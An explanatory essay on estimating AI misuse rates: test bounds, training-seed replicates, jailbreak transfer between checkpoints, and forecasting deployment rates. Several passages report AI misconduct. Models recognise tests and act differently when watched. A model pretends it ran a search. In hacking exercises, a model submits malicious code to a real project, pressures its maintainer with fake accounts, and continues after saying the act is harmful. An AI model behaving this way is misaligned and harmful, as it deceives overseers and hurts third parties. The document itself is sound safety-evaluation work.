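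The misuse rate can rise above a test's upper bound when users change what they request. Suppose a model always helps with one type of harmful request and never with any other, and this type makes up one in 10,000 of the harmful requests that users send. The misuse rate is 0.01%, and a test of 3,000 prompts will probably find no misuse and give an upper bound of 0.1%. If users discover what works and send it more often, so that it makes up one in 100 harmful requests, the rate rises to 1%, ten times the bound, without any change in the model.

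We can extend the bound to cover limited shifts in the mix of requests. If no type of request becomes more than ten times as common as it was in the tested population, the misuse rate can rise at most tenfold, because it is an average across types, weighted by how common each one is. A bound of 0.1% then becomes 1%. But this limit doesn't apply to types of request that were absent from the tested population, and people who want harmful answers have a reason to look for them.

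A developer who expects the mix of harmful requests to change can apply the rule of three to each type of request separately, as drug researchers do for patients of different ages. If only 30 of the 3,000 prompts were of a certain type and none drew a harmful answer, the upper bound for that type is about 10% rather than 0.1%. If that type grew to half of all harmful requests, the test results could not rule out an overall rate of up to 5% from that type alone.

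Forecasters could also test their forecasts more rigorously by predicting one month's requests from the previous month's, or by leaving out a whole language or topic and predicting its results, instead of splitting requests at random. Jones and colleagues suggest updating the forecasts continuously while a model is in use, so that new kinds of requests enter the sample as they appear. Forecasts would then rely on outdated requests for less time, but a developer would still learn about a new kind of misuse only after somebody had tried it.

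## What counts as a replicate of a unique checkpoint

Testing more prompts gives a more precise estimate of the misuse rate, but every answer still comes from one checkpoint. A tester may also need replicates (independent repetitions) of the checkpoint, depending on what they want to claim.

A chatbot's training has two main stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict a very large body of text, which produces a base model. In post-training, it learns to act as an assistant and refuse harmful requests. Each stage has its own training seed, so a tester who wants a replicate has six main candidates.

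| New item | What stays the same | Claim it replicates |
|---|---|---|
| Answer | Checkpoint, configuration and prompt | How often this checkpoint complies with this prompt |
| Prompt | Checkpoint and configuration | This checkpoint's misuse rate over a population of requests |
| Copy of the weights | Checkpoint | None, because it is the same individual |
| Post-training seed | Base model and training recipe | What this post-training does to this base model |
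| Pretraining run | Training recipe | What the whole recipe tends to produce |
| Model of the same family | Developer, and often some data and methods | What this developer's models tend to do |

### New answers and new prompts

For a claim about one prompt, each answer from a fresh conversation is a replicate, and the answers can be treated as independent draws. Milička (2024), in *Theoretical and Methodological Framework for Studying Texts Produced by Large Language Models*, warns that such answers are not independent trials, even at a high temperature, because they all come from the same distribution. That warning applies to claims about other prompts, for which a thousand answers to one prompt are closer to a single observation.

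Milička recommends making the prompts as varied as possible. The results then apply to that model when it is run with the same settings and on prompts chosen in similar ways, but they don't extend to other models.

Researchers sometimes sample new answers from a trained model because they cannot repeat the training. *SHARD* (2026) presents a method for making models both safe and helpful. Its developers could not retrain every model with several seeds, so they kept the trained weights fixed and sampled five answers to each of 50 prompts. The results varied by only a few points, so sampling luck probably doesn't explain the method's reported benefits. Another training run might still have given a smaller benefit, and the researchers acknowledge that resampling cannot replace retraining.

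Larsen collected 70,080 answers, which is plenty for describing how four checkpoints respond to harmful prompts. Larsen also suggests that unstable refusals may be a common property of current safety training in models the size of these four. The sample for this broader claim is four checkpoints from three model families.

### A thousand copies of the same weights

A company may run thousands of copies of a checkpoint at once. Copies in the same configuration have the same per-prompt probabilities, so test results from one copy apply to all of them. Results from one patient in a drug trial don't generalize this way because patients differ.

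However, the copies' failures are linked. Suppose someone picks one of 100 harmful prompts at random and sends it once to each of 1,000 copies. In pattern A, where every prompt has a 2% chance of drawing a harmful answer, an average of 20 copies will comply, and the number will nearly always be between 10 and 30. In pattern B, where two prompts always draw a harmful answer and the other 98 never do, the average is also 20, but there is a 98% chance that no copy complies and a 2% chance that all 1,000 do.

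Now suppose the 1,000 models are different checkpoints, each with its own two weak prompts. Any given prompt would then work on about 20 of them. Similarly, an insurer with 1,000 drivers relies on most accidents happening to one driver at a time. An insurer that covered 1,000 copies of a pattern B model would usually pay nothing and occasionally pay 1,000 claims at once.

Linked failures are also easier to fix, because a filter that blocks the prompt that triggers them protects every copy that uses the filter. Copies in different configurations have the same weights but may have different probabilities of misuse.

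### The artifact and the procedure

In 2021, many papers drew conclusions about BERT, a language model from Google, after testing a single public checkpoint. *The MultiBERTs* (Sellam, Yadlowsky and colleagues, 2021) called that checkpoint an artifact and distinguished it from the procedure that produced it, which includes the architecture, the training data and the method of choosing starting weights. Findings about the artifact may not hold for the procedure.

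To study BERT's pretraining procedure, researchers pretrained 25 new models that differed in their starting weights and the order of their data. On most tasks, the original checkpoint scored within the range of the new ones, but it beat all 25 on QQP and did worse than them on SQuAD, a reading test. Small differences in the training setup may explain part of these gaps. Anyone with only the original checkpoint could not have known that its QQP and SQuAD scores were unusual.

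Sellam and colleagues also extended the bootstrap to redraw training runs as well as test examples. This requires several runs, because a single artifact contains no information about how much runs vary. If *R* checkpoints from one recipe have misuse rates *r*₁, *r*₂ and so on, with an average of *m*, the usual estimate of the variance between them is

Σ(*r*ₖ − *m*)² / (*R* − 1)

With one checkpoint, the average is that checkpoint's own rate, *r*₁, and the formula gives 0/0. Adding prompts or answers makes the estimate of *r*₁ more precise, but the formula still gives 0/0.

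In *PolyPythias*, Van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues (2025) applied this approach to models that write text one token at a time. They added 45 pretraining runs to five existing ones, giving ten runs at each of five sizes from 14 million to 410 million parameters. Average accuracy was similar across the runs of each size, but the models often gave different answers to individual questions. Their agreement, measured by Cohen's kappa, was about 0.5, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. If two models would agree on 25% of questions by chance, a kappa of 0.5 means they agree on 62.5%.

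The misuse rate could likewise be the same in every run even if different prompts succeed. Two checkpoints that follow pattern B both have a rate of 2%, though each may comply with a different pair of prompts. A second run would then replicate the rate but not the list of successful attacks.

The ten runs of each size did not always have similar averages. Van der Wal and colleagues found two outliers among the 50 runs, both at the largest size, 410 million parameters, and both with sudden jumps in training error. A developer who trained only one model of that size could have ended up with an outlier and had no other runs to compare it with.

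Larger models have given mixed results. In *Quantifying Variance in Evaluation Benchmarks*, Madaan, Singh and colleagues (2024) pretrained ten 7-billion-parameter models that differed only in their starting weights. The scores had a standard deviation of 0.21 points on HellaSwag, a test with about 10,000 questions, and 1.11 points on HumanEval, which has 164 programming problems. The spread between runs was generally well below the 95% confidence interval for a single model.

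However, this compares one standard deviation with 1.96 standard errors. The standard deviation between runs was larger than one standard error in five of their 14 results. In those cases, if the claim is about the recipe, the usual error bar for one model leaves out a source of uncertainty at least as large as the one it includes. *Physics of Language Models* (2025) reports large differences between pretraining runs of 1.3-billion-parameter models, even when only the starting weights changed. All of these tests measured ability, and none of the models had learned to refuse harmful requests.

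### New post-training seeds

Repeating only the last part of training takes much less compute than repeating pretraining. In *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned two small open-weight models, which means they trained the finished models further on a smaller set of data, in this case ordinary, harmless questions and answers. They repeated each run with five training seeds and tested the resulting models on 440 unsafe requests.

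In the most extreme case, the same base model, data and settings produced one checkpoint that fulfilled 73% of the requests and another that fulfilled 82%. Some of this gap may come from sampling, because the temperature was 0.7 and repeated tests of the same checkpoint gave different scores. With 440 requests, sampling alone would give a standard deviation of at most 2 points, so five scores would span less than 5 points on average. The 9-point gap is the largest found in many comparisons, so the training seed usually mattered less.

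The direction of the effect was more consistent than its size. Fine-tuning on these data made the models more harmful for every combination of model and data, so these runs replicate the claim that such fine-tuning weakens the two models' safety training. A single run would also have supported that claim, but it could have misled a reader about the size of the effect.

Larger models can also vary between seeds, at least in ability. In *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026), researchers fine-tuned a 35-billion-parameter model to reason in Greek. Changing the training seed affected accuracy more than any change they had made to the data or the method. They learned this from one additional training run, which invalidated five conclusions they had already written down.

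The same three checkpoints were similar on some other behaviours but not on all of them. All three always reasoned in Greek, and their reasoning averaged between 132 and 152 words. But the share of answers without the requested final line ranged from 3% to 41%. Stable results on one measure are therefore weak evidence that a recipe's misuse rate is stable.

### New pretraining runs

All of these fine-tuning experiments compared checkpoints with the same base model. Chang, Kuo and colleagues also varied the base model in *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* (October 2026). They used 75 base models with 1 billion parameters from DataDecide, a public collection with three pretraining runs for each of 25 "data recipes" (different sets of pretraining text). They gave each base model the same safety training with two post-training seeds, which produced 150 checkpoints.

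Every checkpoint answered each of 3,212 jailbreak prompts 20 times, for about 9.6 million answers in total. A judge model called WildGuard labelled each answer as a refusal or not. Each checkpoint's profile was a list of 3,212 numbers, one per prompt, giving the share of answers that were not refusals.

Chang and colleagues then correlated the profiles of pairs of checkpoints. A correlation near 1 means that prompts that work unusually often on one checkpoint also do so on the other, and 0 means the profiles are unrelated. The correlation doesn't depend on the overall misuse rate, so checkpoints with rates of 2% and 4% could still have a correlation of 1.

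With only 20 answers per prompt, even two identical checkpoints would have a correlation below 1. To remove this noise, the researchers calculated each profile's reliability, which measures how well one half of its answers agrees with the other half. The corrected correlation is

*r* / √(*ρ*₁*ρ*₂)

where *r* is the raw correlation and *ρ*₁ and *ρ*₂ are the two reliabilities. For one data recipe, checkpoints with the same base model had a raw correlation of 0.930 and reliabilities of around 0.945. Dividing gives 0.984.

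| What the two checkpoints share | Corrected correlation |
|---|---|
| Base model and post-training seed | 0.9999 |
| Base model only | 0.984 |
| Data and pretraining seed, but not the pretraining run | 0.844 |
| Data only | 0.811 |
| Neither data nor pretraining run | 0.779 |

The first and third rows come from one data recipe, and the others are averages over all 25. Pretraining again on the same data changed which jailbreaks worked almost as much as pretraining on different data. In every data recipe, the last two rows kept the same order and the correlation was much higher for models that shared a base model. The results changed little when Chang and colleagues used another set of safety data for one recipe.

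The 0.844 comes from Chang and colleagues' attempt to recreate a base model. They pretrained it twice more with the same seed, starting weights and data order. The new models were only slightly more similar to the original, and to each other, than models trained with different seeds. Even with the same seed, chips can add numbers in a different order, which can change the rounding.

In a separate check, two training runs with the same seed differed by a few parts in a million in nearly all their groups of weights after one step. By the end of a full run, one recreated model was 94% as far from the original as a model with a different seed would be. A developer who lost a checkpoint's weights therefore probably couldn't recreate the same model by training again with the same seed.

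### Which attacks carry over to another run

These differences affect what a red team can conclude from one checkpoint. Chang and colleagues compared 91 attack templates, each of which disguises different harmful requests in the same way. The same template worked best on both checkpoints in 67% of pairs when post-training was repeated with a new seed, but in only 27% when pretraining was repeated on the same data.

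Individual prompts carried over more often. A prompt that worked at least nine times in ten on one checkpoint did so on another checkpoint with the same base model 75% of the time. This fell to 61% when the other checkpoint came from a different pretraining run on the same data, and to 59% when the pretraining data was different.

Checkpoints from different runs still share many weaknesses. Chang and colleagues took the tenth of prompts that worked best on one checkpoint and tried them on a checkpoint from another run on the same data, where they worked 93% as often. Profiles were more similar between runs on plainly harmful prompts than on jailbreaks. For one data recipe, two pretraining runs had a correlation of 0.890 on plainly harmful prompts and 0.814 on jailbreaks. A list of successful attacks is therefore useful when testing a retrained model, but the new model may have weaknesses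 that the list doesn't cover.

The profiles were distinctive enough to identify a pretraining run. Given one checkpoint's profile, the researchers always picked out the other checkpoint with the same base model from a set covering all 75 runs. With 50 random prompts instead of 3,211, they still succeeded 98% of the time. The same method identified the data recipe correctly for only 24 of 50 checkpoints.

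### How far one checkpoint's rate is from the recipe's average

The data recipe affected how often jailbreaks worked more than which ones worked. Chang and colleagues attributed 49% of the variance in the 150 checkpoints' overall rates to the data recipe, 32% to the pretraining run and 19% to the post-training seed. These shares are uncertain, with a 95% interval of 12% to 70% for the data recipe.

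About half of the variance therefore came from differences between checkpoints that had the same recipe. If we use one checkpoint to estimate the average rate for its recipe, the standard error is 3.44 percentage points. The recipes' averages had a standard deviation of 3.5 points, so the error is about as large as the differences between recipes that a researcher would want to measure. Chang and colleagues also ranked pairs of recipes by testing one checkpoint from each. In 23.4% of comparisons, the order was the reverse of the one based on six-checkpoint averages.

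The remedy resembles the choice between more prompts and more answers per prompt. If *P* is the variance between pretraining runs and *Q* is the variance between post-training seeds, then with *R* pretraining runs and *S* post-training seeds for each,

variance of the recipe's estimated rate = *P*/*R* + *Q*/(*RS*)

This leaves out the error from testing each checkpoint, which is small because there are so many answers to a fixed list. Before correction for the judge's errors, the three shares were 51%, 31% and 18%. Combined with the 3.44 points, they give a *P* of about 7.5 and a *Q* of about 4.3, in squared percentage points.

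| Pretraining runs | Post-training seeds for each | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 3.4 points |
| 1 | 2 | 3.1 points |
| 1 | unlimited | 2.7 points |
| 3 | 1 | 2.0 points |
| 3 | 2 | 1.8 points |

Three pretraining runs, each with one post-training seed, give a smaller error than any number of post-training seeds on one base model. But they take far more computing time. One pretraining run of a 1-billion-parameter model took Chang and colleagues about 745 hours on a single H200 chip, compared with about 30 hours for post-training.

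### The judge and the size of the models

WildGuard wrongly flagged many refusals on these jailbreaks. Two of the researchers labelled 400 answers by hand without seeing its labels. After weighting the sample to represent all the answers, they estimated that WildGuard flagged about 98% of the answers that were not refusals, but that only 53% of the answers it flagged were non-refusals. Correcting for these false alarms lowered the average rate across the 150 checkpoints from 52.8% to 27.8%, with an interval of 23.0% to 32.4%.

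False alarms could also have inflated the correlations. Checkpoints with the same base model often write nearly identical answers, so the judge may make the same mistake on each. To check this, the two researchers labelled another 1,200 answers from four checkpoints. The uncorrected correlation was higher for checkpoints that shared a base model than for those that shared only their data, by 0.156 with the researchers' labels and by 0.203 with the judge's labels for the same answers.

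The researchers' labels support the main finding, but less precisely, with an interval of 0.036 to 0.294. The judge may have exaggerated the difference, but there is too little data to tell by how much. The two researchers disagreed fairly often about what counts as a refusal. When they settled their disagreements, the final label more often matched the original label of the researcher who had written down the study's predictions. However, each researcher's original labels also gave a higher correlation for checkpoints with the same base model.

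An answer can also comply with a request in a harmless way, so not every failure to refuse is misuse. Chang and colleagues repeated part of the analysis with WildGuard's label for harmful answers and got similar correlations, so the finding is probably not just a product of counting harmless compliance as misuse.

A bigger limitation is that the largest models had 1 billion parameters, far fewer than commercial chatbots. The effect of sharing a base model was 0.204 at 150 million parameters, 0.211 at 300 million and 0.171 at 1 billion, but three sizes are too few to predict the effect in much larger models. The tested models also complied with jailbreaks far more than 2% of the time, so the error of 3.44 points may not apply to a model with a low misuse rate.

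Larger models trained with different seeds may end up more alike than smaller ones. Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel (2025), in *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds*, compared the token probabilities of models from the PolyPythias collection that had different seeds, at several points in training. The models first became more similar, then less similar as they began to use context. After that, the larger models slowly became more similar again, but the smallest never did.

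But Fehlauer and colleagues studied only models with up to 410 million parameters, and none had safety training. They also found that the models agreed well on common words but still differed greatly on rare ones. Even models that agree on most text could therefore respond differently to an unusual request.

### Other models of the family

A developer's next model is a poor replicate of its last one, because the data and methods usually change along with the seed. The misuse rates of Anthropic's five Claude models, for example, differ because of both deliberate changes and chance, and the test alone cannot separate the two. The rates still describe those five models, which may interest someone choosing a developer.

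Models in a family aren't independent either. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that when two models both got a question wrong, they were more likely to give the same wrong answer if they came from the same company or had the same architecture. Two of Meta's Llama models agreed on 97% of the questions they both got wrong, probably because one was built on a text-only relative of the other.

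More accurate models also tended to share more of their errors, even though many came from different companies. Milička gives two likely reasons why models resemble one another: developers train them on similar web text, and train newer models partly on the output of older ones. These errors were not misuse, but they are a reason to be cautious about treating 20 models as 20 independent tests of whether AI helps with a certain kind of request. If someone sends a refused request to another company's model, the second answer may not be independent of the first.

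### Why a claim about one checkpoint needs no retrained models

Suppose a tester runs a checkpoint on 10,000 random prompts and measures a misuse rate of 2%. The developer then trains nine more checkpoints from the same recipe, and their rates average 5%. The average for all ten is 4.7%, but the first checkpoint's rate is still about 2%, because the other nine have no effect on the answers its users get.

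The retrained checkpoints would therefore be a worse reference class than the checkpoint's own answers. A patient's future happens only once, so the best substitute for repeating it might be an identical twin. Chang and colleagues apply this term to models, calling two checkpoints with the same base model "MZ (monozygotic) twins". But a tester who wants to know how a checkpoint responds to a prompt can sample answers from that checkpoint, so a twin is unnecessary.

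Retrained checkpoints can still help when direct evidence is scarce. If a tester has only 20 prompts about one kind of crime, results from closely related checkpoints may give a better starting estimate, just as partial pooling uses results from other policy areas.

### When people need to know about the recipe

The same test of 10,000 prompts measures the checkpoint's own misuse rate to within about 0.3 points, but it supports a much weaker claim about the training recipe. Suppose rates vary between training runs with a standard deviation of 1 point. A second checkpoint's rate would then differ from the first's by more than 1 point about half the time. If the standard deviation were 0.01 points, the two rates would be almost identical. We cannot tell from the 10,000 answers which of these is true, because they all come from one training run and so amount to a single sample of the recipe.

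Two or three runs are better than one, but they measure the spread only roughly. If rates follow a bell curve, the true standard deviation could plausibly be anywhere from about half to six times the one calculated from three runs. Chang and colleagues got a more precise estimate by combining results from 25 data recipes, assuming that runs vary by a similar amount in each.

Many claims and decisions depend on the training recipe. A researcher may report that one method of safety training beats another, a regulator may approve a method for future models, and a developer must choose the data for its next model before that model exists. In each case, a difference between two checkpoints might come from variation between training runs instead of the methods or data.

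Companies also keep updating their models, and a misuse rate measured before an update may not predict the rate after it. *Similar Models Learn Differently* (2026) compared six versions of a base model that differed only in the last part of their pretraining data. After a first stage of post-training on example answers, all six refused harmful requests about equally often. After a second stage on pairs of better and worse answers, the version that had seen safety data at the end of pretraining refused significantly more often than four of the other five. Two checkpoints with the same misuse rate could therefore respond differently to the same update.

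A developer can test each new checkpoint to decide whether to release it, and Chang and colleagues similarly suggest that a new pretraining run may need its own red-teaming. But this testing doesn't help with decisions made before training, and it misses checkpoints the developer never sees, such as those customers create by fine-tuning an open-weight model on their own data. The experiments by Fraser and colleagues show that even harmless data can make such a checkpoint less safe.

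Pretraining the largest models several times just for a safety test is probably too expensive. Developers could repeat the post-training with several seeds and use smaller models to estimate how much variation pretraining adds. Neither method measures the variation between pretraining runs of the large model itself.

A developer who trains several versions should also report how it chose the one to release. Suppose it runs the post-training with five seeds and releases the checkpoint with the lowest misuse rate. Given the variation between post-training seeds that Chang and colleagues found, that checkpoint's rate would be about 2.4 points below the average for the five. A fresh test would give the correct rate for the released checkpoint, but anyone who ran the same post-training once should expect a higher rate.

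## Whether the test rate carries over to deployment

A large test can measure the released checkpoint's misuse rate precisely, but only for the requests and configuration used in the test. Applying that rate to real use assumes that test transcripts and users' conversations are exchangeable, meaning that knowing whether a conversation came from the test or from a user would not change its estimated chance of misuse.

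The overall misuse rate in tests doesn't carry over to deployment, because testers send mostly harmful requests and users mostly don't. The rates may still be the same for transcripts with matching requests, configurations and earlier messages. If so, a developer could measure a rate for each type of request and weight it by how often users send that type. But this estimate could be wrong because users change their requests after a refusal, the model may recognise a test, the company may change its safeguards or weights, and earlier answers can affect later ones.

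### What real users send

*Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, an OpenAI study by Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, compares forecasts of a new model's misbehaviour with what happened after release. The researchers took random conversations between users and an older model, cut each one off after a user's message, and had the new model write the next answer. A language model checked that answer for 20 kinds of misbehaviour. After the release, the same language model checked the answers users received. The study covers about 1.3 million conversations and four releases between August 2025 and March 2026.

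The 20 categories include both misuse, such as help with crimes, and the model's own misconduct, such as inventing facts. The table shows some of the results for GPT-5.4. The second column comes from OpenAI's "Challenging Prompts" test, a list of real prompts that had made earlier models misbehave.

| Category | Unsafe answers in the test | Forecast per 100,000 answers | Rate after release per 100,000 answers |
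|---|---|---|---|
| Non-violent wrongdoing | 0.0% | 12.0 | 11.4 |
| Violent wrongdoing | 2.9% | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| Extremism | 0.0% | 1.3 | 4.6 |
| Hate | 5.7% | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Violence | 16.9% | 11.5 | 13.7 |
| Sexual content | 6.7% | 92.1 | 110.2 |

The test rates are generally much higher than the rates in use because the test contains only difficult prompts. The ratio varies too much by category for a single conversion factor to work. The test rate is about 60 times the rate in use for sexual content and about 1,200 times for violence. For non-violent wrongdoing, the test found no violating answers, but about one in 9,000 answers in use was violating.

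The test also did poorly at predicting whether a new model would be safer than the last. For violent wrongdoing, the test rate and the rate in use moved in opposite directions all three times the model changed. In the 13 cases where a category's rate in use changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the test predicted the direction of the change 7 times and the simulation 12 times. One likely reason is that the list consists of older models' failures, and a new checkpoint can have different weaknesses.

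A simpler forecast, that each category's rate would stay the same as the previous model's, was harder to beat. For GPT-5.4, the simulation was more accurate than this forecast in 11 of 20 categories, but its average score was no better. Williams and colleagues point out that the simulation was more accurate in 8 of the 11 categories where the rate changed by a factor of 1.5 or more. That comparison favours the simulation, because a forecast of no change must be wrong by at least that factor in those categories, and nobody knows in advance which ones they will be.

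To find out how much changes in users' requests mattered, Williams and colleagues had GPT-5.4 answer conversations from its own period and from GPT-5.2's. The results suggest that with a perfect simulation of the live service, the largest remaining error would have been a factor of about 2.5. Forecasts based on WildChat, a public collection of chats from 2023 and 2024, were off by an average factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for recent private data. OpenAI had expected WildChat's forecasts to be worse, since people who volunteer their chats may leave out sensitive ones.

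These results concern ordinary traffic over a few months and are weaker evidence about people who try something else after a refusal. In the earlier traffic example, a plainly harmful request succeeds 1% of the time and a disguised one 30%. If 100 people ask plainly and everyone who is refused tries once more in disguise, they send 199 requests and get about 31 harmful answers. The rate is then 15%, although a test of the plain requests would have given 1%. The simulation doesn't capture these retries because it generates only one answer per conversation, so no user reacts to the new model. In preliminary experiments, simulating several turns did not noticeably improve the forecasts.

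### When the model recognises a test

Suppose a model recognises 60% of the prompts in a misuse test as tests and refuses all of those, but complies with 5% of the rest. The test rate is 0.4 × 5%, or 2%. Users who send the same requests will get harmful answers 5% of the time, as long as the model doesn't mistake their conversations for tests. If the model recognised 98% of the test prompts, it could comply with every real request and still have a test rate of 2%.

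Models can often tell tests from real use. Williams and colleagues showed transcripts to GPT-5.2 and asked whether each came from a test. It classified as tests between 98.9% and 100% of the transcripts in each of six groups of conventional tests, and 5.38% of real conversations. It classified simulated conversations as tests at nearly the same rate as real ones, 5.12%.

We can't use the 98.9% as the recognition rate in the calculation above, because a model that can spot a test when asked may not think about it while answering. When asked about transcripts from a mathematics contest, GPT-5.2 identified 99.93% as tests, but it never mentioned an alignment evaluation in its own reasoning during the contest. In tests for scheming, it mentioned one in 26.8% of cases, compared with 0.018% in real use. None of the six groups was a misuse test. OpenAI says many of its conventional tests use prompts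 from real traffic, which should make them harder to recognise.

Models' ability to recognise tests also makes it hard to tell why a newer model does better. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) found that Anthropic's models released after Claude Mythos 5 attacked outsiders far less often in simulated hacking exercises. Those models also suspected much more often that they were in an alignment test. The researchers could not tell how much of the improvement came from better behaviour and how much from recognising the test. The problem may be growing, since thezvi, in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, quotes OpenAI's finding that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of evaluation awareness than GPT-6 Astra.

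Building tests from real conversations works well for chat, but tests of agents also need realistic tool responses. Williams and colleagues had a language model simulate those responses for coding tasks by OpenAI employees. Another model was shown a real run and a simulated one and judged which was real. It chose the simulated run 11.6% of the time when the simulator had no extra information. This rose to 49.5%, about the rate expected from guessing, when the simulator had the original run, the code as it stood at the time, a database of past tool responses and read-only network access.

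### Different safeguards or weights under one name

SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) describes biological risk tests on several variants of the same checkpoint with different safeguards. With the outer filters switched off, an early variant rarely refused requests about evading screening. After SecureBio told OpenAI, the company supplied an updated variant that refused every request. Variants with the full safeguards refused throughout. A tester who identified the model only as "GPT-6.2 Astra" could have reported a misuse rate on this task of either nearly 100% or zero, depending on the variant.

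Developers keep changing models and their safeguards after release. On October 7, 2026, OpenAI published *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026), a separate safety report for an update to two existing products. Anthropic corrected its June 9 system card for Claude Fable 5 two days later, noting that the card had described an initial version of one set of safeguards. A conversation in November may therefore involve different safeguards from those in the launch report, and sometimes different weights.

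Small technical differences between testing and deployment can make a forecast inaccurate. Williams and colleagues made their largest error for GPT-5.4 on "calculator hacking", in which the model uses its browser as a calculator while acting as if it had run a search. This is misconduct by the model rather than misuse by a user. They forecast 1.7 cases per 100,000 answers and found 35.2 after release, 21 times as many. The weights were the same, and most of the gap seems to come from differences between the simulation software and the live service's software.

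Misuse rates also change over time under the same product name. For a typical category, Williams and colleagues found more variation between weeks of one model's deployment than between one model and the next. Some of this variation came from changes in users' requests and some from updates to the system prompt, but the data do not show how much each contributed. A misuse rate therefore needs a date as well as a configuration.

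### Answers that depend on earlier ones

Answers from separate conversations are independent, but within one conversation the model's earlier answers are part of its input, so an early result can change the chance of later ones, as in Dawid's urn.

Suppose someone sends ten harmful requests in one conversation. Each has a 1% chance of success until the model complies once, and a 50% chance after that. About 90% of such conversations contain no harmful answers, but the others often contain several, so on average 3.1% of all answers are harmful. A test that sent each request in a new conversation would measure 1%. The rate within a conversation could also be lower than in the test, if a refusal made the model more suspicious of later requests.

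A developer can measure misuse over several turns by testing whole conversations and counting each as one observation. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) has separate sections for jailbreaks with fixed prompts and jailbreaks over several turns. These two kinds of test measure different rates, so averaging their results would not improve the estimate of either.

The run is a better unit than the individual action, because counting actions can exaggerate the evidence. In July 2026, AISI ran 122 hacking exercises and found 19 unsanctioned actions on the real internet, 17 of them by Claude Mythos 5. The Hacker News' *Claude Mythos 5 Tried to Backdoor a Real Open-Source Project in Testing* (2026) reports that most of the actions came from a single agent pursuing one plan. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports unsanctioned actions in 9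 of Mythos 5's 43 runs. That is 21%, with a 95% Wilson interval of 11% to 35% if the runs were independent.

### Replaying one past event

Testers can learn from repeating a past event, such as the most serious of those runs. AISI had asked Mythos 5 to retrieve protected data from a simulated network. The model instead found an unrelated software project on the real internet, submitted malicious code to it and created fake accounts to pressure its maintainer. This was the model's own misconduct rather than misuse, because no user asked for it, but a tester could replay a misuse case in the same way.

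Long tasks exceed the amount of text a model can take in, so the software periodically replaces the older part of the transcript with a summary. Järviniemi and colleagues took the summary from just before Mythos 5 submitted the malicious code and restarted the same model from there. They kept the task and the rest of the summary fixed, and added between 0 and 16 statements indicating that the maintainer was a real person outside the test and that the internet was real. They tested nine different numbers of statements, with 25 replays for each.

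Unlike the original, the replays used a language model to simulate the internet, so that nobody could come to harm. The researchers also reworded the summary to remove terms such as "persona" and "sim", which had wrongly described real people as part of the exercise. They counted a replay as continuing the attack if the model harmed the maintainer, tried to, or prepared to.

With all 16 statements in place, Mythos 5 continued in all 25 replays. When the researchers also added a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK", it continued in three of 25. The Wilson intervals for these two rates are 87% to 100% and 4% to 30%.

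| What the testers repeated | Result for Mythos 5 |
|---|---|
| The exercise from the start | Unsanctioned actions in 9 of 43 runs |
| The run from one point in its transcript (Anthropic) | Started the attack in 83% of replays |
| The run from just before the malicious code, with 16 statements (AISI) | Continued in 25 of 25 replays |
| The same with "DO NOT ATTACK" (AISI) | Continued in 3 of 25 replays |
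| 100 new simulated exercises, five runs each (AISI) | Tried to deliver malicious code in 60% of runs |

The 83% comes from Anthropic's own replays, which Kumari, in *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test*, contrasts with 0% to 13% for three other models. The rates in the table do not conflict, because they start from different points. The chance of the original event is a product:

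P(attack) = P(a run reaches this point) × P(attack, given that it has)

The replays measure only the second factor, which is how often the attack follows once a run reaches the point where the replays start. From there, almost any sampling seed would have led to the attack, so it wasn't due to an unlucky seed. The replays don't measure how often a new run would reach that point. The attack on the maintainer came from one of 43 runs, which by itself is compatible with a rate anywhere from 0.4% to 12%.

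AISI also chose this transcript because an attack had occurred, so the replays are like many answers to one prompt on which the model is already known to fail. The 100 new exercises are a better basis for a wider claim. Their 60% rate has a standard error of 2.2 points if runs of the same exercise are independent and 4.9 points if they always have the same outcome. This rate applies to exercises that begin after several failed attempts, not to hacking tasks in general.

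In replays with about four added statements, Mythos 5 usually said, when asked, that an attack would harm a real person and was outside the exercise, but it attacked anyway when it resumed the task. Five of the other models often did the same, though for some of them the gap between answers and actions nearly disappeared when the question was simply whether the maintainer was real. Asking a model whether a request is harmful may therefore reveal little about whether the model will carry it out.

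### What system cards report

Companies publish most of their misuse rates in system cards. To judge how far a rate might carry over to deployment, a reader needs several details, including how much data it is based on. For example, Anthropic's rate for Claude Fable 5.1 has a margin of 0.73 points, which corresponds to about 3,600 independent answers if the margin is a 95% interval, but about 950 if it is one standard error.

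The amount of data matters most when the reported rate is zero. On OpenAI's extremism test, all four models from GPT-5 to GPT-5.4 gave unsafe answers 0.0% of the time. In use, their rates were 0.1, 2.0, 0.8 and 4.6 per 100,000 answers, so the test could not distinguish models whose rates differed by a factor of more than 40. In September 2026, OpenAI added a general warning to its card for GPT-6 Astra, in the part about the model's own misconduct, that a lack of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings.

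Changes to the test also make cards hard to compare. *Section 8*, a summary of part of the card for Claude Mythos Preview, gives a harmless response rate of 97.84%, 1.4 points below Claude Opus 4.6's rate. It also lists changes to the test since earlier cards, including a new category for illegal drugs. If the overall rate is an average across categories, adding a category changes what the rate measures. The two rates are comparable only if Anthropic scored both models on the same test set.

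Composite scores are harder still to check against real use. Anthropic described the level of misaligned behaviour in Mythos 5 as low when it released the model, using a measure that combines deception by the model with cooperation in misuse by a user. A model could cooperate with misuse more often and deceive less often while its score stayed the same. To support a forecast, a system card would need to report the misuse rate separately, along with the number of prompts, the answers per prompt, the configuration, the judge's error rates and the population the interval applies to.

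### Checking a forecast after release

A developer can treat the misuse rate from testing as a forecast of the rate in deployment and check its calibration. Before the release, it publishes the expected rate, the judge, the dates of the check and the groups of conversations it will examine. Afterwards, it counts the misuse cases in each group and compares the results with the forecast.

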